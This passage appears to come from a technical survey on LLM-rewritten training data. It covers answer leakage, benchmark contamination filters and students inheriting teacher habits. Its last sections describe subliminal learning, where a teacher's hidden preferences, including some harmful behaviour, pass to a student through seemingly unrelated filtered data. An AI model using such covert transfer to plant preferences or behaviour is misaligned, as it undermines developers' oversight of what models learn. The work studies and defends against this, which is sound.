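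The prompt probably makes a large difference to how much of the answer leaks into the rewritten question. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), the prompt for writing issues has a rule headed "NO SPOILERS" and bans file paths, internal function names and line numbers unless the original description mentions them. *Sphinx* (2026), a project on reviewing code changes, tells the model to identify functions and variables from the change and to define the "modification logic". That may suit its purpose, but a benchmark question written this way would test little more than the ability to follow instructions.

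Showing the solver a hidden test also makes tasks easier, and it changes what a student model learns. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 600 tasks with several kinds of description. It produced 319 successful solutions from the original issues, 328 from model-written ones and 390 from descriptions that consisted of a hidden test's code and output. The researchers then trained small student models on equal numbers of successful solutions. On 500 new issues, the student trained with model-written descriptions tried to reproduce the bug 379 times. The student trained with hidden tests tried only 127 times, presumably because its training examples already contained a reproduction. Their success rates (7.7% and 7.3%) were too close to tell apart.

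A rewritten question can reveal the answer by mentioning an unusual input. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected real code changes that had introduced a defect that was later fixed, then asked models to make the same changes without telling them about the defects. In one case, the new code read the output of a Python generator twice, although a generator yields its values only once. The fix takes one line, but all eleven models missed the problem. A description that mentioned generators being read twice would probably have revealed the problem.

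Five of the models completed the original task and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases on average. They fixed the defect in 91.2% of cases when the description specified it. This gap overstates the value of the hint, because the models given the hint started from later code and only had to make the repair. Patel and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the task the same and adding a general request to consider edge cases and missing details. Success rose from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, but fell from 17.0% to 13.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. A rewriter that adds "remember to handle edge cases" can therefore change a score even if it doesn't name any specific edge case.

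### Explanations written backwards from the answer

Training data often needs worked explanations as well as questions, and a teacher writes correct ones more often if it can see the answer. If it is given the answer that each friend gets 13 pencils, it might write, "Each friend gets 13, because 3 × 13 = 39, and adding the brother's 9 makes 48, which is 4 × 12." Every step is true, but the explanation starts from the answer, which a student won't have when it works on a new problem.

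Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On 100 difficult problems, the model scored 30% unaided and 98% with a full solution in its prompt. With the solution, its responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 per response to 9. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. These are the scores on two mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

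| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 65.5 |

A filter that checks final answers would have accepted all 1,600 responses. Kim and colleagues blame the missing expressions of doubt, which may help a model notice and correct its mistakes. But the responses written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, so the two effects can't be separated from the table. The teacher also saw complete reasoning, far more than a final answer. When it saw only the short write-up at the end of each solution, its responses were nearly as long and hesitant as unaided ones.

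*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, changing only whether the teacher saw the answer while writing its explanations. When it did, the student's accuracy on MATH-500 was 16.2 points lower, mostly because of explanations that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Instructing the teacher to derive the answer before stating it recovered about two thirds of the loss. Training on explanations written without the answer brought no gain on this benchmark, where accuracy was 95.2% before training and 95.1% after.

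A developer can test a teacher for this tendency by giving it a wrong answer. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), teachers given an answer in their prompt reached a planted wrong answer four to five times as often as teachers that had learned from a tuned prompt instead. This matters for real data because reference answers are sometimes wrong. A teacher that hasn't seen the wrong reference answer would probably reach a different one and so expose the error, whereas a teacher that has seen it may invent a justification for it.

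Independent explanations are safer, but they take more compute. A teacher that succeeds 30% of the time needs over three attempts on average for each correct explanation, and problems it never solves drop out of the data. For coding tasks, *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a compromise in which one model writes guidance while seeing the patch, and a critic deletes any step that describes the patch rather than something an engineer could discover in the unfixed code.

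### Testing variants for leakage

None of the available tests catches every kind of leak, but they have different blind spots.

Withholding the reference answer from the rewriter is mainly a precaution. To test whether seeing the answer causes hints, a developer can rewrite a sample of items twice, with and without the answer in the prompt, and have someone count the hints in each set. If the counts are similar, the rewriter is probably solving the problems itself or following an instruction that invites hints. This comparison is impossible when the source item is the patch, because the rewriter has to see it.

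Another option is to give a weak model both the source items and the variants. Suppose it solves 80 of 200 source items and 98 of the variants, with 30 items changing from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The gain is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15. That suggests a leak, but clearer wording could also explain it, so a person should read the 30 newly solved items.

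An unchanged score doesn't rule out a leak either. If a model got 34% of the source items right and then gained and lost correct answers at the average rates for programming form, its score would stay at 34%, even though every variant contained the formula. To reveal a leak, the weak model must also lack the step that the hint supplies but be strong enough to use the hint.

A leak may also show up if a model can answer from only a fragment of the variant. For example, "she starts with 48; subtract the 9, then divide by 3" is enough to get 13 without the rest of the pencil problem. The formula for the fruit doesn't give $22 by itself, so it makes sense to ask for the method as well as the answer. *DistDebug-Bench* ran a similar test after file paths in an early version exposed the original issue number. Models given only the project name and that number scored zero. A model that does answer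 from a fragment may instead have memorised the source item, so it is useful to test it on the same fragment of the source, where there is one.

The easiest test is to search for solution terms that appear in the variant but not in the source. For the pencil problem, the terms are 48, 39 and 13, and the search would flag the variant that contains 48. For code, the terms are the names of the files and functions in the patch. The search would miss the fruit formula, which contains none of the results 12, 10 and 22. It would also miss paraphrases such as "the routine that decrypts the file", and any distractor that the rewriter removed.

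False alarms are common too, since a number can match by coincidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore search for the answer's digits and then have an LLM judge review each match. Cohen's kappa between the judge and two human annotators was 0.88 for student messages and 0.81 for tutor messages, but on only 30 examples of each. This method also misses any leak that contains no matching digits.

### Leaving enough information

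Removing hints can make a question impossible to answer. Besides the 22 tasks with leaks, Dan and colleagues found 141 whose main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. For example, one task's instructions were to use the name of an application's folder. Two systems reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample".

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that task writers who know the answer build in assumptions without noticing, and that these may become visible only when someone reads the solution. A model that has seen the patch may well make the same mistake when it rewrites the question.

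The range of suitable wordings can be narrow, as with the earlier function `pick(x, d)`, which returns the default `d` if `x` is missing. Suppose a hidden test checks that `pick(0, 7)` returns 0.

| Description | Effect |
|---|---|
| Return x, or d if x is empty. | Too vague, because 0 might count as empty |
| Return x unless it is `None`, in which case return d. | States the behaviour and leaves the code to the model |
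| Use `x is None`, because `x or d` fails when x is 0. | Gives away the code and the mistake to avoid |

Dan and colleagues' engineers followed a rule that leads to the middle version. If the correct patch adds behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instructions must state the behaviour, but not how the patch implements it. For example, one task from the email program Tutanota originally told the model which block of code to change in the `decrypt` function. The repaired version says which error the program should report when decryption fails.

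Dan and colleagues checked each repair by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the patch, write a solution from the new instructions alone. They accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a strong test of whether the instructions are sufficient, but it can't detect leakage, because instructions that contained the whole patch would pass most easily. A developer therefore needs separate checks for insufficient instructions and for leakage. Patel and colleagues checked their model-written descriptions for both and kept 492 of 815 candidate tasks.

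Tests often call functions by name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore supply the required names and parameters with the task. This tells the model something about the structure of the fix, but leaving them out would cause correct solutions to fail. In other tasks, the test depends on how the original programmer happened to write the patch. Dan and colleagues discarded these tasks because any description detailed enough to make them fair would also have given away the solution.

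## Keeping test items out of rewritten training data

A variant that preserves the source's meaning and doesn't reveal the answer can still contaminate a benchmark if it is effectively a test question and ends up in a student model's training data. This can happen in two ways. The source may be a web page that contains a copied test question, which the rewriter rewords so thoroughly that a search for the question's text no longer finds it. Or the source may be clean, and the rewriter may add a test question it learned during its own training.

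A rewriter is probably most likely to supply a question from memory when it is prompted to fill gaps. Fujii and colleagues built SwallowMath, the mathematical counterpart of SwallowCode, by prompting a model to tidy up worked problems from the web and add whatever an incomplete question lacked. If a web page has only the first half of a well-known test problem, a model that has memorised it may well complete it with the original numbers.

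In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that n-gram searches often miss reworded test items, while embedding searches produce many false positives. Their method uses an embedding search to find the k training items most similar to each test item, then has a strong language model judge whether each is the same question. Later methods work in much the same way, but most developers still rely on string matching.

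### What rewording does to string matching

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a filter that first checks whether a training text shares any 13-gram with a test item. If not, the filter divides the number of shared 7-grams by the number of 7-grams in the shorter text and flags the training text if the ratio is high. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, splits a test question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and finds what share of them occur in the collection. A question counts as clean if the share is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more.

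Both methods would miss the crayon version of the pencil problem, which shares no run longer than two words with the original.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined how common such duplicates are in the training data for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, about 260 GB of text. For each test item, they took 100 of the most similar texts from each of five datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged.

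They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced the filters that several developers have described, and measured what share of the confirmed duplicate pairs each would have removed:

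| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50-character matches) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These figures probably understate how well the filters work on raw data. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data with 13-grams, which presumably removed many of the easy cases.

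A training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the two are different problems. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same algorithm solves both. Pairs of different problems that share an algorithm make up 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP ones, while paraphrases in the same language make up only 10% and 19%.

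A string filter can't be expected to find the different problems, and it isn't obvious that a developer should remove them. Other MBPP tasks involve computing the volume of a sphere or finding the even numbers in a list, which any programming course would cover. The 100% figure therefore reflects how ordinary MBPP's tasks are as much as it reflects Olmo's filtering.

The judge also makes mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem. It wrongly judged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates to be duplicates. They conclude that their contamination estimates are lower bounds. But an item counts as contaminated if even one of its pairs is judged a duplicate, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pairs. The false alarm rate was 4.5% for unrelated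 MBPP pairs. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, an item with 100 pairs and no duplicates would have a 99% chance of being wrongly counted as contaminated.

The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed many false alarms, but its error rate is unknown. The MBPP result still looks fairly reliable, because about 90% of the items have a duplicate as their closest match. The 75.9% for CodeForces is much less certain, partly because that share is only 28%. The judge also raised no false alarms on 46 unrelated or loosely related CodeForces pairs, but with so few pairs, its false-alarm rate could still be over 6% by the rule of three.

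### Whether training on duplicates raises scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. If training on duplicates improves scores on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the model has become better at the benchmark but not at the wider skill.

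One of the benchmarks was MuSR, from which they used murder mysteries that a program generates from a tree of clues. To make a semantic duplicate, they had GPT-4 write a new story from the same tree, in some cases after changing clues that don't affect the answer. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the task and wrote a different solution. It also wrote worked reasoning for the training examples. Accuracy is in per cent:

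| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | not reported | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new story from the same clues | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | not reported | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
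| MBPP, no fine-tuning | not reported | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so training on a duplicate of a mystery gave no extra advantage on that mystery. The gain came from practice on this type of puzzle and from Claude's reasoning. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, accuracy reached only about 82%.

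The experiment doesn't show whether new mysteries with unrelated clues would have helped just as much. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained on the non-duplicate texts most similar to each benchmark and found no gain. For MuSR, though, the most similar texts in Olmo's data weren't murder mysteries, so this comparison can't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practice on the same type of puzzle. If practice is enough, removing every duplicate of a test item won't remove the advantage as long as other puzzles of that type stay in the data.

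Training on paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles made almost no difference to scores, so rewritten test items don't always raise them. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo's earlier training data, which makes the ZebraLogic results hard to interpret.

The control benchmarks are weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scores 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance might not improve on the control even if its reasoning had improved. The control for ZebraLogic is a set of science questions. The control for MBPP is HumanEval, where the semantic duplicates raised accuracy by nearly 12 points, which looks like a more general gain in programming. The MBPP figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so some of these differences may be noise.

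### The experiment at "natural" rates

Training on nothing but duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller dose. They had found that about 40% of the texts in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates of the MBPP item in question. That gives 0.001 × 0.4, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts for each item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen items was as follows:

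| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. The result for Olmo 3 is the least convincing because the versions trained with and without duplicates were level after five passes, and part of the final gap came from the version without duplicates getting worse. For both Qwen models, the version trained with duplicates was already ahead after five passes.

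This dose is probably not natural for MuSR. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The MBPP estimate is also uncertain. In an appendix, Spiesberger and colleagues report tens to a hundred duplicates per item among some 350 million texts, a rate over a thousand times lower than that estimate. The lower figure may count only the pairs that the judge read. Either way, the 10 to 11 points show what such a dose can do but are a poor guide to how inflated published scores are.

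However, rewriting could increase a model's exposure to test items. Olmo's pretraining data contains relatively few deliberate rephrasings. If a developer rewrites every web page in four styles, as in WRAP, and keeps the original, one copied test question becomes five versions, and a string filter may find only the original.

### Two common reassurances

Developers of rewritten datasets often report finding very little text that overlaps with benchmarks. Niklaus and colleagues checked their rephrased web text for 10-grams that also occur in their benchmarks. In the worst case, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057%.

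This is good evidence that the data contains few verbatim copies, but weak evidence about reworded ones. If the search caught 6% of duplicates, as the 13-gram filter did for CodeForces, the data would contain about 100,000 duplicates, or nearly 1% of the documents. Nobody has measured what share of rephrased web text the search catches, so the real number could be much lower or higher. Some of the flagged documents may not contain test items, since ten words in a row can be a stock phrase.

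A share of documents is also the wrong measure, because a benchmark is tiny compared with a training set. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 5,991 documents could contain each one four times. The share of test items with a duplicate would be more informative.

For SwallowCode, Fujii and colleagues looked for exact matches with the HumanEval and HumanEval+ prompts and for files with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. They found neither. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words (or other units) that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either:

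J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a file contains all 50 distinct words of a prompt plus 200 others, the similarity is only 50/250, or 0.2. The exact-match search would find an unchanged prompt, but the rewriter was told to write its own description of each function, so few prompts would survive unchanged. The check can therefore rule out close copies of about the same length as a prompt, but not a reworded prompt inside a longer file. Fujii and colleagues checked SwallowMath against GSM8K and another benchmark, MATH, in the same way, with the same result.

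The SwallowMath paper also considers whether the rewriter might have added test problems from memory. The rewriter's knowledge ends in December 2023, so the paper tests student models on GSM-Plus, a mathematics benchmark released in 2024. A student trained on the original web text scored 35.75, and one trained on SwallowMath scored 46.52. Since the rewriter can't have seen GSM-Plus, the paper attributes the gain to better data rather than contamination.

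But GSM-Plus consists of GSM8K test problems with changes such as new numbers, new wording or added irrelevant details, and GSM8K has been public since 2021. Suppose the pencil problem were in GSM8K and GSM-Plus had a version with 15 pencils in each box. A rewriter that had memorised the original could have put the crayon problem, with its solution, into SwallowMath. A student trained on SwallowMath would then be better prepared for the 15-pencil version, even though that version didn't exist when the rewriter was trained.

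The release date only rules out the possibility that the rewriter remembered the exact problems in GSM-Plus. SwallowMath raised scores by 10.8 points on GSM-Plus and 12.4 on GSM8K, which suggests that the student didn't just memorise GSM8K's answers. Many answers in GSM-Plus are different, so memorisation alone should have produced a much smaller gain there. But a student that had learned the methods from duplicates would improve on both. None of this shows that SwallowMath is contaminated, because clearer worked solutions could easily explain the gain too, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

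### The filter for Nemotron 3.5

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, NVIDIA describes a filter that looks for paraphrases and translations as well as copies. It compares the models' post-training data with 30 benchmarks in four steps:

1. **Normalise.** The program reduces each training sample to its question or task, and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
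2. **Find candidates.** It calculates what share of a test question's 8-grams and 13-grams occur in the sample. It also cuts both texts into overlapping 512-byte pieces, embeds them and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two pieces. For each test question it keeps the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each measure.
3. **Judge.** If the n-gram share is at least 0.5 or the similarity is at least 0.75, Claude Opus 4.6 compares the two texts. It can label the sample a copy, a paraphrase, a problem whose solution yields the test answer, or a problem that needs the same method. The other labels are for harmless similarity. It also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
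4. **Remove.** The program deletes samples with one of the four contaminating labels and a rating of 3 or 4.

NVIDIA tested this on planted duplicates. It altered every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of tasks for an agent working at a command line. It mixed the results with 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. A model other than the judge wrote the paraphrases and translations. The percentages are the shares of planted duplicates that at least one of the three signals (n-grams, embeddings or the judge) matched to the right question:

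| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Some words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Across all the alterations, the judge alone found 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench duplicates and 79.1% of the GPQA ones, with one false positive. N-gram matching alone found about a quarter of the duplicates. Some of the misses are excusable, since a question that has lost most of its words may no longer reveal anything about the test item.

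These results are much better than those of string matching, but they probably overstate how much the filter catches in practice. The test included 49 altered versions of each question, while the settings for the real data send the judge at most 24 candidates per question. With that limit, the filter could have found no more than about half of the altered versions. NVIDIA must have lifted the limit for the test or applied it to smaller batches. It acknowledges that a contaminated sample always stays in the training data if it isn't among a question's top candidates, so some duplicates may remain when a test question has a great many of them.

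The filter removed 20,671 samples from the real data, about 0.09% of the total. But these samples matched 1,808 test questions, 6.0% of those checked, including a quarter of MATH-500. Over two thirds of the matched questions came from MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark of exam questions. Some MATH-500 problems had been translated into Chinese and altered to ask for the sum of the answer's numerator and denominator, so an answer of 3/5 would become 8. Such a sample shares almost no n-grams with the test question, but a student that learns to solve it can also solve the original.

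NVIDIA used this filter on post-training data, but most rewritten web text goes into pretraining, where there is far more data to search. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed their 260 GB of data, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

### A procedure for rewritten data

1. **Decide what counts as a duplicate.** A developer should at least remove copies, paraphrases and translations of test items. Whether to remove a different problem that needs the same method depends on what the benchmark score is supposed to show.

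2. **Filter the source before rewriting.** String matching works best at this point, because a test question copied from the web still has its original wording. If a later check flags a source item, its identifier makes it possible to delete all its variants as well.

3. **Filter again after rewriting.** If a variant matches a test item but its source doesn't, the rewriter probably supplied the item. To test its memory directly, a developer can give it the first half of some test items with the usual prompt, and check whether the rest comes back with the original numbers.

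4. **Search by embedding, then judge the closest pairs.** The order matters. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small classifier that found 125 of 140 MBPP duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. Suppose a million texts contain 400 duplicates of a test item. Applied to all of them, the classifier would find about 357 duplicates and raise over 7,000 false alarms. If an embedding search first picks out 1,000 texts that include the 400 duplicates, the classifier finds the same 357 with only about four false alarms.

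5. **Plant known duplicates.** Put some test items into the source data after the first filter, run them through the real rewriter and prompts, and count how many of the resulting variants the later checks find. If they find 150 of 200, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. If the same checks also removed 300 real duplicates, there were probably about 300/0.75 = 400, so 100 remain. The interval for the catch rate puts that number between about 70 and 135. As with errors planted in code, the true number could be higher. The planted items have to come out again before training.

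6. **Keep a test written after the cutoff.** Its problems should be newer than the training data of the rewriter and the student, and newer than the source text. They should also be new in substance, which rules out altered versions of an older benchmark. Suppose rewriting the training data raises a student's score by 12 points on an old benchmark and by 3 on the new test. Contamination would be a likely reason, though the new test might simply be harder to improve on. A third benchmark from the same field, on which the student already scores well above chance, would help to separate the two.

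## Testing whether the student has picked up the teacher's habits

Even if every variant is faithful and the dataset contains no leaked answers or test items, training on it can still change how the student behaves. The variants share the teacher's word choices, layout and most common solutions, and a student trained on millions of them learns these along with the content. Some of these habits are obvious in the training text, but others can't be detected by reading it.

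| Artefact | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Names and layout | The student writes `is_prime` when the task asks for `isPrime` | Count cases in the student's output |
| Stock phrases | Answers open with "Certainly!" | Count them |
| Claims to be the teacher | A student built on Llama gives its name as ChatGPT | Ask for its name in several ways |
| Shared errors | The student writes `x or d` to supply a default, as the teacher does | Compare the two models' wrong answers |
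| Less variety | Most of its stories have the same plot | Measure how spread out the outputs are |
| Hidden preferences | A student trained on sentences about software starts to favour dolphins | Compare it with students trained on other data |

### Function names and the MBPP result

The style rewrite in SwallowCode raised the student's HumanEval score by about 9 points, but its MBPP score fell by about 10. Fujii and colleagues attribute the drop to function names. Their rewriting prompt follows Google's style guide, which calls for lower-case names with underscores, whereas MBPP's tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. If a student has learned the convention and writes `is_power_of_two` instead, Python reports that the expected name "is not defined", and the test fails even if the code is otherwise correct. Fujii and colleagues concluded that MBPP penalises good style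 and dropped it from all their experiments.

The student loses points on MBPP when it gives a function a different name from the one the tests call. This is a real failure to follow an interface, because MBPP's usual prompt includes sample tests that show the name, though the lost points are a scoring artefact if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can find the right algorithm. HumanEval can't detect this failure because each of its prompts already contains the first line of the function, including its name. When Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP, they removed the benchmark that had exposed this side effect of their method.

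Reporting two scores would have been better. If the student passes 40 of 100 tasks as written, and 52 after a script makes each expected name point to the student's function, the 12 extra tasks are interface failures. Comparing the 52 with the corresponding score for a student trained on unrewritten code would show whether programming ability had changed. Fujii and colleagues give neither a rescored result nor a count of the undefined-name errors, so part of the fall could have another cause.

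This habit probably came more from the prompt than from the rewriter itself, since any capable model given that style guide would rename the functions. The developer can therefore change the prompt, for instance by telling the rewriter to keep public names unchanged. Fujii and colleagues also warn that their data may reflect Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's own naming and problem-solving tendencies, which would be harder to remove with an instruction.

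### Phrases and sentence patterns

Models have recognisable styles even when they answer the same question. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only the first token of each response, it was right about 50% of the time. Shuffling the words of each response hardly lowered the accuracy, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses. The classifier still scored over 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the responses. Accuracy was lower on summaries of the responses, but still well above chance.

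Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, set a harder test with models from eight families, where guessing gives 12.5%:

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words and formatting removed | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols removed as well | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase by a language model | 71.9% |
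| Full paraphrase with all of the above removed | 55.9% |

The accuracies are lower than those of Sun and colleagues partly because the study included more candidate models, used a simpler classifier and trained it on much less text. Both studies suggest that a developer can't fully remove one model's style by passing its output through another. The second model also adds its own style. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) presents a method for identifying a student's teacher, but doesn't establish which model the method would identify if one model had written the training text and another had rewritten it.

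In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared runs of words did not reliably identify a student's teacher, but that students copied the teacher's habitual sequences of parts of speech. For example, "clear goals and steady progress" follows the sequence adjective, noun, conjunction, adjective, noun. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports the same kind of copying on prompts outside the training data, even after formatting markers that the students had learned were removed. Deleting a teacher's characteristic phrases from the variants may therefore leave its sentence patterns in place.

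However, the student doesn't become a copy of its teacher. Modarres and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish three distilled models from their teachers. The classifiers were right 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most distillation studies also use answers that the teacher composed itself. A rewriter's influence may be weaker when it rewrites human text, because the variants keep some of the source's wording and structure.

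It is easier to test whether the student claims to be the teacher. Searching the variants for the names of models and their makers should find most of the text that teaches this claim, and asking the student what model it is, in a few dozen different wordings, will show whether it has learned to make it. But the web contains many copied chatbot conversations, so a student trained only on the original text may also call itself ChatGPT. Evaluators need to ask that student the same questions before attributing the claim to the rewriter.

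### Shared errors and less variety

A student may also learn its teacher's mistakes. If a rewriter regularly supplies defaults with `x or d`, which wrongly replaces 0 with the default, the student will probably do the same. The direct test is to ask the student for many functions that supply a default and run them with x = 0.

A developer can look for inherited mistakes that nobody has thought to test for by comparing the student's and teacher's wrong answers on a multiple-choice benchmark. If both models answer a four-option question wrongly and choose at random among the wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. Real models agree more often because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose the student and teacher agree on 180 of the 300 questions both get wrong (60%), while a student trained on the unrewritten data agrees with the teacher on 135 of 300 (45%).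 The 15-point difference is evidence that the first student has picked up some of the teacher's errors.

*Entropy* is a common measure of variety. If a model makes choice i with probability pᵢ, the entropy of its choices in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 3 bits for a model that chooses equally often among eight ways of opening an answer, and 0 for one that always opens the same way. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on records of Claude's work. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, such as opening and editing files, but its entropy was 0.41 bits lower. That is roughly equivalent to choosing among a quarter fewer equally likely actions (2^(−0.41) ≈ 0.75).

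This comparison doesn't show that training on Claude's records caused the narrowing, because the student may have been less varied to begin with. Measuring the same model before training, or after training on another teacher's records, would help settle the question. For rewritten data, it makes sense to measure the variants before training a student, because repetition is already visible in them. Niklaus and colleagues, for example, found identical openings in Qwen 3's rewrites.

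### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each request) to tell the teacher that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter discarded any output that contained anything else. A student trained on these numbers, without the system prompt, named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training.

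Results were similar with code and mathematical reasoning. A teacher with broadly harmful behaviour also passed some of this behaviour on through numbers. The effect was strong when the teacher and student started from the same *base model*, meaning the same set of trained weights, and mostly absent when they didn't.

A much smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues, repeated in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why the base model matters. A small network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits without being trained on any images of them. Because both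 networks start from the same weights, changes that bring the student's extra outputs closer to the teacher's also bring its digit outputs closer. If their initial weights differed, matching the extra outputs would require different changes, which needn't help with digits.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for language models. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and this slightly changes the probability of every token it writes, including numbers. The student can fit those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. Part of the shift is specific to one model's weights, so it fits another model's outputs less well.

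*Hard distillation* trains the student only on the tokens the teacher wrote, while *soft distillation* also gives the student the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the teacher didn't write. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that a hidden preference transfers under hard distillation as well as under soft distillation, where transfer might be expected. This matters for rewriting because a dataset of variants contains only the tokens the teacher wrote.

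### Dolphins in faithful paraphrases

Number sequences are not much like rewritten text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026), Gisler, He and Qiu tested paraphrases instead. They had Claude write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about a software update that improved performance. They then told GPT-4.1 nano in a system prompt that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase each sentence about 15 times, stressing in each request that the paraphrase had to preserve the original intent.

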